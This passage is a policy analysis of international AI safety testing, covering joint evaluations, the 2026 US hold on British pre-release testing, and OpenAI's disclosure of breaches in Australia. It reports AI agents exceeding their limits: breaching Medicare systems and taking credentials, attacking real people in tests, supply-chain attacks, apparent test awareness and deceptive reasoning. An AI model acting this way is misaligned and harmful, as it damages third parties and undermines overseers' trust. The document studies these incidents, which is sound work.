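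To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as file readers. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. A third group required care, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

The models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These rates are far below those in the language test, but they do not measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools incorrectly. Such failures were common. With 156 tasks, the margin of error for one model in one language is about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

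Grading was harder than in the language test. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and another on 23% to 41%. Some human graders forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to judge. A few agents seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity for a social security application and then advised the user to use "such simulations" responsibly.

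Australia, Britain and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking strand on two open models, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Greater randomness in the output worsened one model's results but not the other's. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their ability. The institute recommends trying settings on a few tasks first and checking that every task is solvable.

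The United States did not take part in the exercise, but the other institutes used software that CAISI had published for one of the two hacking benchmarks. Publishing a tool can therefore help foreign testers even when its maker does not participate.

### The first best-practice document

In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests graded by software, often with the help of another AI model.

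The most useful advice on elicitation is that testers should explore a model's behaviour on two to five questions, refine their instructions using 70% to 80% of the questions, and keep the other 20% to 30% for the final score. Otherwise they may choose instructions that happen to suit particular questions and report a score that the model could not repeat on new ones. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

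The members also advise testers to:

- keep full logs, with the model version, provider and settings;
- check AI graders against human judgements on a sample;
- look for cheating, such as searching for the answers online;
- report any sign that a model knew it was being tested.

The guide leaves out tests of agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. It also doesn't explain how to build a test or interpret the results. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs several of these missing parts, which are also the ones governments have most reason to keep secret.

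In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, the network's members listed what information testers should share. They left open how to measure a model's awareness of a test when the model does not mention it, and which steps a tester with little money should take first.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that testers be open by default. Where they have to withhold dangerous questions, they can still describe how they built the dataset and publish invented examples. The institute adds that testers could send jailbreaking methods securely to a model's developer or to government bodies such as the Network's members. None of the joint tests that the members have published included this kind of sharing.

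### Three levels of sharing

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what the British and American institutes should share with the Network. If an item would be useful to other members, the institute would then check whether it contains a company's sensitive proprietary information and whether a leak could help others build more capable AI or endanger national security.

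If both answers are no, the item is a "no brainer" and the institute shares it by default. Examples include testing standards and definitions of an AI incident. If either answer is yes, the item is "high trust", and the institute doesn't share it with the Network but may share it with particular allies. Everything else is a "gray area", where the institute decides case by case.

Companies have made similar distinctions. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, divides biology test results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that stay private.

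Four real items show how Thurnherr's framework might work, though the placement of the second and third is a matter of judgement:

| Item | Level | Would an alliance matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, AISI's testing software | No brainer | No, because it is already public |
| Hacking scores from the agent test, with the models named | Gray area | Not much for these models, but more for a model that could do serious damage |
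| OpenAI's report to the EU on its agents' use of a German wiki | Gray area, or high trust if it reveals how OpenAI monitors its agents | Only partly, because an alliance does not remove the duty to protect company secrets |
| American and British results on OpenAI's o1 before its release | High trust | Yes, because the two governments already trust each other with secrets |

An item's level can change over time. Once OpenAI had released o1, the same results moved into the gray area, because rivals could test the model themselves. The members have also made gray-area results easier to share by publishing the scores without naming the models. This protects the developers, but a government choosing between the models can't tell from the scores which is safer.

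Thurnherr's framework classes definitions of incidents as no-brainer and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies as high-trust, but it has no category for incidents in which a model misbehaves without a security breach. This gap matters more after the wiki incident. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad and will need frequent revision.

### The UK–Canada partnership

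Britain and Canada, both members of the network, renewed a more ambitious arrangement on 13 October 2026. It builds on a May 2024 partnership between their institutes. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) announced the renewal while Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was visiting London.

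According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the governments will regularly exchange information on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks and testing methods, and work on common security standards. They promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which is a pity because these could be the most valuable parts. Much of a tester's skill is hard to write down, and in the 2024 pilot the teams resolved their disagreement by going through the model's answers together.

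The two governments will send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", even though their civilian institutes already belong to the same Network. This is good evidence that officials think the intelligence alliance offers protection that the Network lacks. The governments have not announced any report sent this way.

### Breadth or depth

There is no public sign that the Network as a whole has exchanged anything very sensitive. Its joint tests relied mostly on public benchmarks, and the organisers cared more about methods than results. Members may share more in private, but Adan and colleagues point out that an institute that shares widely could lose its access to developers' models.

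The Network's broad membership has still produced knowledge that an alliance would probably have missed. Kenya supplied Kiswahili speakers and ten new fraud tasks, and Singapore led the language test and half of the agent test. Neither country belongs to Five Eyes, so a Five Eyes test would have needed a special arrangement to include either of them.

Adan and colleagues propose dividing the Network into core, associate and observer members. Core members would have established institutes, strong cybersecurity and access to everything the Network shares. Separately, they suggest that methods for testing national security risks might best be shared only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence.

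These two proposals would produce different groups. Singapore would easily qualify for a core based on skill, but it is outside the Five Eyes. If intelligence ties decided who received the best methods, Singapore would not receive them, even though it has organised more of the Network's published testing than any other member. A Five Eyes group would also leave out France, Japan and South Korea, which might then put less effort into the common work or build a rival group.

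But if the Network refused to form smaller groups, the American and British institutes would continue to share secrets outside it, as they did before it existed, rather than with all ten members. Temporary groups for particular tests seem the best compromise. Members could choose partners for their skills and security, keep the dangerous questions within the group, and then give the other members the method and its known faults. A group testing a model's hacking ability could include Singapore on those terms, if the developer and the governments involved agreed.

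## The 2026 US hold on British testing of new AI models

The American and British institutes have worked together outside the Network since April 2024, when they signed a memorandum of understanding. AISI summarises it as an agreement to test advanced models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange expert staff. According to Defense One's *US-UK safety pact could shape the future of AI*, the institutes promised at least one joint test of a publicly available model. The deal followed Pentagon-led cooperation between the two countries on military AI ethics.

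### Joint tests and voluntary access

The institutes soon went beyond that minimum. They published a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and another of OpenAI's o1 a month later. AISI's blog lists no joint pre-release test of an American model after that, although AISI has continued to test such models on its own. The institutes were still working together shortly before the hold. In mid-2026 they jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American ones.

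AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Companies have had good reasons to cooperate anyway. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body and helps developers fix flaws before many people use a model.

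In return, AISI gets models early, often with some safety filters switched off. Public models normally refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals learns how well the safeguards work but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

### American limits on foreign users

In June 2026, the Trump administration began to control who could use the most capable American models. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes a June executive order that let federal officials vet a model for national security risks for up to 30 days before its release. Participation was voluntary for developers, and officials had not finished working out the details by 1 July.

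On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down for everyone, including Americans. AP mentions no exception for allies.

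The department lifted the block on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on general sale, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations. A few days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would, at the administration's request, temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers.

In July, CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which organisations could use the companies' restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) notes that CNBC relied on two unnamed people and that the White House called participation voluntary. But Anthropic had just spent 18 days unable to sell its newest models, so any company that received a request had a strong reason to agree.

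### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, while only vetted people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly, because it answers more questions about hacking and biology.

AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 first. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. The Financial Times, which broke the story, found that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

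On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

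On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between the two newspaper stories. Nobody has published the dates on which the White House made and withdrew the request. If the hold already covered Mythos 5.1 when the model was released, the hold lasted about 40 days.

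Most of this account depends on people whom the newspapers did not name:

| Claim | Public evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access | Firm |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Politico's two unnamed sources, then an unnamed British official | Fairly firm, though no document is public |
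| The request explains what Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 | Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | Likely |
| British lobbying changed its mind | The Telegraph | Weak |

Politico's two sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official defended the request, which makes Politico's report more credible, since someone inventing a story to embarrass the White House would be unlikely to defend the request.

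### The American reason

The official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared new models with partners. This is a serious argument, because if a model can find unknown flaws in power station software, American engineers need time to fix them, and every extra organisation with access increases the risk of a leak.

According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a commentator's blog post, members of a Discord group reached a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. That incident did not involve AISI. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has said that the AI companies themselves lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, withholding a model from AISI removes one of the smaller risks but leaves the main one,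 which is theft from the companies.

The argument is also weaker because Britain uses much of the same software as the United States. While American engineers repair a flaw, British hospitals and power companies remain exposed to it, and British officials who don't know about it can't warn them. Early British tests could also have found flaws that the Americans missed, giving both countries more time to repair them.

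The US could have protected American systems without shutting AISI out. If the US review takes 30 days and the company launches its model on day 31, requiring the US review to finish first leaves AISI no time to test the model before release. Letting AISI start on day 15 would have given the Americans a two-week lead and left the British two weeks for their own tests.

The official also gave a blunter reason, unrelated to repairing software: "Because they're American companies." This suggests that at least part of the administration sees early access as something that belongs to the United States and that it can grant to allies when it chooses.

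### Other explanations for Anthropic's decision

Anthropic has not explained why it left AISI out and declined to comment to Politico. The American request is the most obvious explanation. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. These terms closely resemble those on which it restored Mythos 5 in June.

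The official said that having American officials review a model first was "our policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the handling of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) states that the institute tested the model before its public release. The two cases are compatible if American officials had finished reviewing Astra before OpenAI gave it to AISI, but neither OpenAI nor the White House has said so. The White House may also have made its request between the two companies' decisions, or treated Anthropic more strictly after the trouble in June.

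Anthropic may have acted without a specific instruction. After losing access to its own customers in June, it might well have decided that sending an even stronger hacking model abroad was not worth the risk. In that case, the June order would be the real cause, and the September request would only have formalized what Anthropic was already doing.

Anthropic may instead have worried about AISI's own security. In July, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations, and the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. Mythos 5.1 came out during the pause, and the model in the incident was its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore had a reason to wait, and perhaps little to gain from submitting a model for hacking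 tests that AISI was not running.

But the pause can't be the full explanation, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra during the same period. It did so in a fully simulated environment, so the model's attacks reached nobody. AISI could presumably have offered Anthropic the same kind of test, and tests on subjects other than hacking.

Anthropic might also have been short of time before the launch, but it gave ten working days to METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Haste alone would not obviously explain dropping a British tester while keeping an American one. Some form of the American limits fits the facts best.

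### The British response and the end of the hold

In press accounts of the dispute, British ministers did not attack the White House publicly. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph's report that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied privately. The Telegraph also reported that the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Politico's report of the request had named only Anthropic and OpenAI.

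*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that American developers could give Britain early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration, but were not required to. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so at that point the reversal was known only from one newspaper's reporting.

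Narayan's lobbying may have worked, or the United States may have finished its review, since the original request was to last only until that point. AISI had announced its tighter security ten days earlier, which could have reassured the Americans. The administration was also changing its approach to AI more generally, and on 9 October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. There is too little public evidence to choose between these explanations.

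On 12 October Narayan was due to warn in a speech in London that AI companies needed better security and could not be left to regulate themselves. According to Butcher, the minister planned to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on how infrastructure companies report AI-related breaches. These changes would not give AISI a right to test models, because they apply to the companies that run power grids and water systems, not to model developers.

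### What AISI has tested since

AISI has published results for at least one American model released after the reversal. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI posted on 1 December, reports on the institute's hardest simulated computer network. In April, a model completed one of these networks for the first time, but that network imitated a small company with weak defences. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a way in.

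Both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate is at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer should not get this result.

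After the test, Britain's NCSC, which had advised AISI on the design of its networks, said that organisations must reassess their resilience now. A government with its own testers can, as here, base a warning on an experiment it ran itself and explain that warning to the companies that need to act on it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra before or after its November release. AISI wrote that it expects to test frontier models from other companies "in the future", so it had apparently not yet run recent Anthropic or Google models on Zero Energy. AISI has not published a test of Mythos 5.1 either. The hold has formally ended, but outsiders can confirm restored access for only one of the two companies that the White House asked to wait.

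### Tests that AISI missed

The hold may have affected more than one release. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but neither company confirmed it.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
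|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | AISI tested it, but the timing is not public |

AISI's clearest loss was access to Mythos 5.1. It could test Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer from the day it went on sale, and because the two are the same model, it could have learned something about how Mythos 5.1 behaves in ordinary tasks. But Fable 5.1's safeguards block much of the work on hacking and biology, the subjects on which governments most need answers. AISI also lost the chance to have faults fixed before the launch.

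METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 before release, but only for its ability to do AI research. The group relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It added a few tests of its own, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted the published summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text. The evaluation was not meant to replace a government test of hacking or biological weapons risks.

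A second opinion would have been useful on each of Anthropic's judgements about those risks. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon but, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It called the model's hacking skills the strongest of any model it had released. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cyber tests.

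American officials may have provided that opinion. The stated purpose of the hold was to let them test the models first, and CAISI or another agency may have examined Mythos 5.1 in detail. No results appear to be public, so unless British officials received them privately, they had to rely on assurances from the developer and the US government, which had told them to wait.

The hold caused only part of the loss. Because of its own pause, AISI could not have run its most dangerous hacking tests in September even if Anthropic had sent the model on time. But the hold did take away time for tests of biology and deceptive behaviour, and for hacking tests in full simulation. At seventeen days, it was also longer than the whole period METR had for its work, so even a short hold can use up the time available before a launch.

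### Does a second tester find more?

Both OpenAI and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, so their findings can be compared directly. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* concludes that, across its alignment tests, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. AISI found nearly the opposite in one setting. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked off-limits targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 did. Some of its actions were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install.

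Both results can be true. A model might break the rules in 2% of office tasks, down from 4% for its predecessor, but in 30% of hacking tasks, up from 20%. If most of the developer's tests resemble office work, the average improves even though the model breaks the rules more often in the tasks that could do the most damage. AISI also turned off the filters that are supposed to block such attacks, so it measured what the model tried to do rather than what would reach a victim.

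To its credit, OpenAI gave AISI's alignment tests a section in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But anyone who read only OpenAI's summary would have thought Astra was simply the better-behaved model. AISI published its full findings on 28 September, while the hold was in force.

A second tester can also disagree about what a result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models realised they were in a test. Improved training should also make the models behave better for customers, but an improvement that was only a reaction to the test could disappear in real use.

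These are only two examples, and a third tester might add much less than the second. They also come from published work, which is more likely to report interesting disagreements than confirmations. Still, they make it hard to argue that American testing made British testing unnecessary.

### What the alliance did

Britain's membership of NATO, AUKUS and the Five Eyes did not prevent the hold. Britain announced its new military AI partnership with the Pentagon two days before Politico's story.

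A political instruction, delivered as a request, held up British testing of Mythos 5.1. Alliance rules offered little protection against this because they mostly cover information that governments own. Mythos 5.1 belonged to a company, and as far as is known, nobody had classified it.

The 2024 agreement did not help either. One of its aims was to share access to models, but the institutes could share only what developers gave them. CAISI had no authority over a White House office, even if its staff wanted their British colleagues to have the models.

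Britain's status as an ally may have affected the terms of the hold. The American official spoke of sharing the models with partners after the review, so the hold delayed British testing without ruling it out. Washington would presumably not have offered later access to a country it distrusted. Later access is of some benefit, but much of the reason for testing a model is gone once it has launched.

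Narayan, a civilian minister, is the only British official whom the press has linked to the end of the hold. The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ reportedly warned ministers about AI attacks around the same time, but there is no report that they raised AISI's access with their American counterparts, though they may have done so privately. GCHQ's NCSC also helped AISI tighten its security, which could have made it easier for Washington to lift the hold. Neither possibility is evidence that the alliance ended the hold.

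Britain could require developers by law to submit their models to AISI before selling them in the country. This would work if a company were merely reluctant, but not if the American government were determined to prevent it, since Washington showed in June that it could stop foreigners from using a model altogether. A developer given conflicting orders by the two governments would probably obey Washington and delay its British launch.

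Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. It could help British testing companies grow, and it could study neglected problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. They argue that AISI could be an honest broker in such research because it belongs to neither AI superpower. These are sensible uses of its staff, but they would not have given the British government knowledge of Mythos 5.1's capabilities before its release.

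## OpenAI's breach of Australian government sites: how an ally was told

Australia belongs to both AUKUS and the Five Eyes, and few countries have closer security ties with the United States. In September 2026, it learned from an OpenAI email that the company's AI agents had got into Australian government websites three months earlier.

### What the agents did

OpenAI trains and tests its models partly by giving them research questions like those ordinary users ask. In June 2026, one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI gave the task to an experimental internal model that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed Australian government sites in ways they "were not authorised to".

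*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of that statement. The model had trouble finding the figures, then got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and the federal agency Services Australia runs the reporting service. The model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

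The company's agents also visited three other public bodies, with less serious results:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a public crime-mapping tool gave a model internal settings and logs.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and retrieved survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the public should have been able to see.
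- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. They also tried to bypass access controls, and failed.

On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported another breach, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth site.

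The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the Medicare breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Not everyone accepts the word "hack". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog's compilation of press reports, cites an analysis by the news site The Record, which found that a 2025 upgrade had opened part of the portal to guests. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, told The Record it was "still unclear" whether the incident was a hack. That analysis came before OpenAI's fuller account, in which the model also took credentials and read source code, so the case for calling it a breach is now stronger.

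### Who knew, and when

Almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages became public on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the response. Together with the Guardian's reporting, which Bot Mutiny collects, they give this order of events for the Medicare breach:

| Who learned of it | When | How |
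|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | By 12 August | Its own review of past training and testing |
| Services Australia's cyber team | 11 September | A daily check of a public inbox |
| Technology executives at the agency | 14 September | A "heads-up" from its security chief |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September | Services Australia |
| Prime minister's office, cyber security coordinator, Australia's AI Safety Institute | Nine days after OpenAI's email | Government channels |
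| The public | 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |

The delay is usually given as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. That figure combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email, and using Australian dates for both gives 83 days. For about the first 55 days OpenAI did not know what its model had done, and for the remaining 29 it knew but did not tell Australia.

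Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor Services Australia's caught the intrusion at the time. OpenAI began reviewing old runs only after the Hugging Face breach in July, and the review covered billions of them. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

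The second part was OpenAI's choice. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company wanted to finish investigating and give Australia a full account. This reason has some merit, because first reports are often wrong, and a government that receives a false alarm from a company may take the next one less seriously.

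But after a four-week wait, the notice Australia received still turned out to be wrong about credentials. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed any. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The error mattered because an agency that thinks its credentials are safe has less reason to change them. A rough warning in August, followed by corrections, would have served Australia better.

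OpenAI also chose a poor address for its email, an inbox meant for security tips from the public. It sent the email at 2.42am Australian time, and Services Australia's staff opened it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, when the signals directorate heard about it.

Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI had offered in the email to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence, but the Guardian found that Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, 12 days after the email and a day before the prime minister spoke in public. The messages show that by then staff had started to worry that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

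Richard Marles, the acting prime minister at the time, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, though the security team had by then known for weeks.

OpenAI told the other agencies separately: the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales bureau on 18 September and the health and welfare institute on 24 September. The first two are state bodies, which don't answer to the federal government. For over a week, a federal agency and a state department each knew part of what had happened, and anyone who wanted to know how far OpenAI's agents had gone needed information from both.

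Albanese made the breach public while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described it in a UN speech and told Altman he was disappointed. An Australian inquiry would also consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September, US time, and Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise again on 6 October.

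### Did an American agency know first?

There is no public evidence on whether any US agency knew about the Australian breaches before Australia did, and neither government has addressed the question in any known account.

American officials had several possible ways of finding out. They were in regular contact with OpenAI about its new models that summer. Smalley and Greig report that the company's agents had also tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website, and had copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission in a way their trainers had not authorised. An American investigator who asked OpenAI about those cases might have heard about Medicare too. But OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the US government, and it had already refused to answer similar questions from members of Congress.

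The order of events in Canberra is some evidence that no warning came through allied channels before the email arrived. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's Five Eyes agency, would be the natural recipient of a warning from the NSA or CISA, but it heard about the breach from Services Australia on 15 September. If an American partner had warned it in August, it would presumably have contacted Services Australia first. The simplest reading is that there was no warning, though one could have gone to another office or stayed secret.

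No published account mentions AUKUS playing any part, which is unsurprising given its focus on military equipment.

Four days after the breach, the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their June warning about frontier AI. The Australian agency signed it, but did not learn for another 12 weeks that an American model had already got into an Australian government system.

The alliance might have done better if its members had compared their website logs. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, linked swarms of AI agents to attempts on the Australian health institute and two American sites in May and June, and also found crude hacking attempts by AI agents against Library and Archives Canada. Large government websites receive such attempts all the time, so a single agency would have little reason to investigate further, but three allies together might have seen the same odd visitors asking the same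 kinds of research question. A standing intelligence partnership should be good at this, yet a small non-profit seems to have done it first. However, OpenAI has confirmed only that much of this activity overlaps with cases it is reviewing, and nobody has shown that the activity is connected to the Medicare breach, so it is far from certain that pooling logs would have caught that breach.

OpenAI held the information about the breach and had no duty to share it with Canberra. As far as is known, nobody had classified any of it, and OpenAI needed no export licence to disclose it, so secrecy rules do not explain the company's silence. By early October, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the logs of what the agent did.

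### AISI's seven days

Two weeks before OpenAI's team wrote up the Medicare breach, AISI also had an accident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had asked AI agents to solve a cyber security challenge, with access to the open internet and, as in many of its tests, some safety filters disabled.

According to figures quoted by Cyber Daily, AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action on the live internet against real people and organisations that nobody had told it to attack. One model took 17 of the 19 such actions. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies that model as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and attributes the other two actions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

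The attacks took place from 25 to 28 July. According to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, they failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm. AISI's staff noticed the activity on 28 July and began investigating within an hour. They stopped the tests and, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports, briefed Britain's NCSC the same day. A week later, on 4 August, AISI published a blog post and a 35-page technical report.

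OpenAI's delays look worse beside this:

| | AISI | OpenAI (Medicare breach) |
|---|---|---|
| From the first activity to discovery | 3 days | About 55 days |
| From discovery to telling the government concerned | Same day, its own government | 29 days, a foreign government |
| From discovery to a public account of its own | 7 days | 47 days |

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because AISI had 122 recent runs to examine and OpenAI had billions of old ones. AISI is also a public body whose purpose is to find alarming behaviour in AI models, and the models it examined belonged to someone else. OpenAI faced possible prosecution and a loss of customers. These differences mostly explain why OpenAI took so long to find the breach, but they do much less to excuse the 29 days that followed.

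Speed slightly reduced accuracy. AISI's blog post describes a single evaluation with one challenge, while the technical paper refers to two challenges. The discrepancy is very unlikely to have harmed anyone.

### What others could learn from AISI's reports

The August report gives incident counts and names the models, the sort of data that the Five Eyes agencies left out of their guide to AI agents. It also lists five factors that may have contributed to the incidents. For example, AISI had switched off some of the developers' cyber safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online.

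A testing team in Singapore or Nairobi could use that list immediately. If the team's own agents had open internet access and vague instructions, it would know to change one or both before the next run.

Unsanctioned action appeared in about 8% of runs. If another institute ran a similar test 20 times, and the true rate were the same, it would have about an 18% chance of seeing none. The rate depends heavily on the model, so the 18% figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a short test with no incidents is weak evidence that an agent will stay within bounds.

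Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* cites another passage, in which AISI reported "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and a severity it had not anticipated. This is an unusually frank admission from a government team that specialises in such tests, and other testers should take it as a warning about their own precautions.

The August report could not explain much about why the agents did it. AISI's researchers returned to that question in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They rebuilt the test in simulation, ran models through it again, and studied the models' actions and written reasoning.

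The researchers found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. For example, an agent might conclude that a programmer did not exist because the programmer's account was fairly new. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, which makes it harder to accept that the attacks were honest mistakes. Models from other developers gave similar but less striking results.

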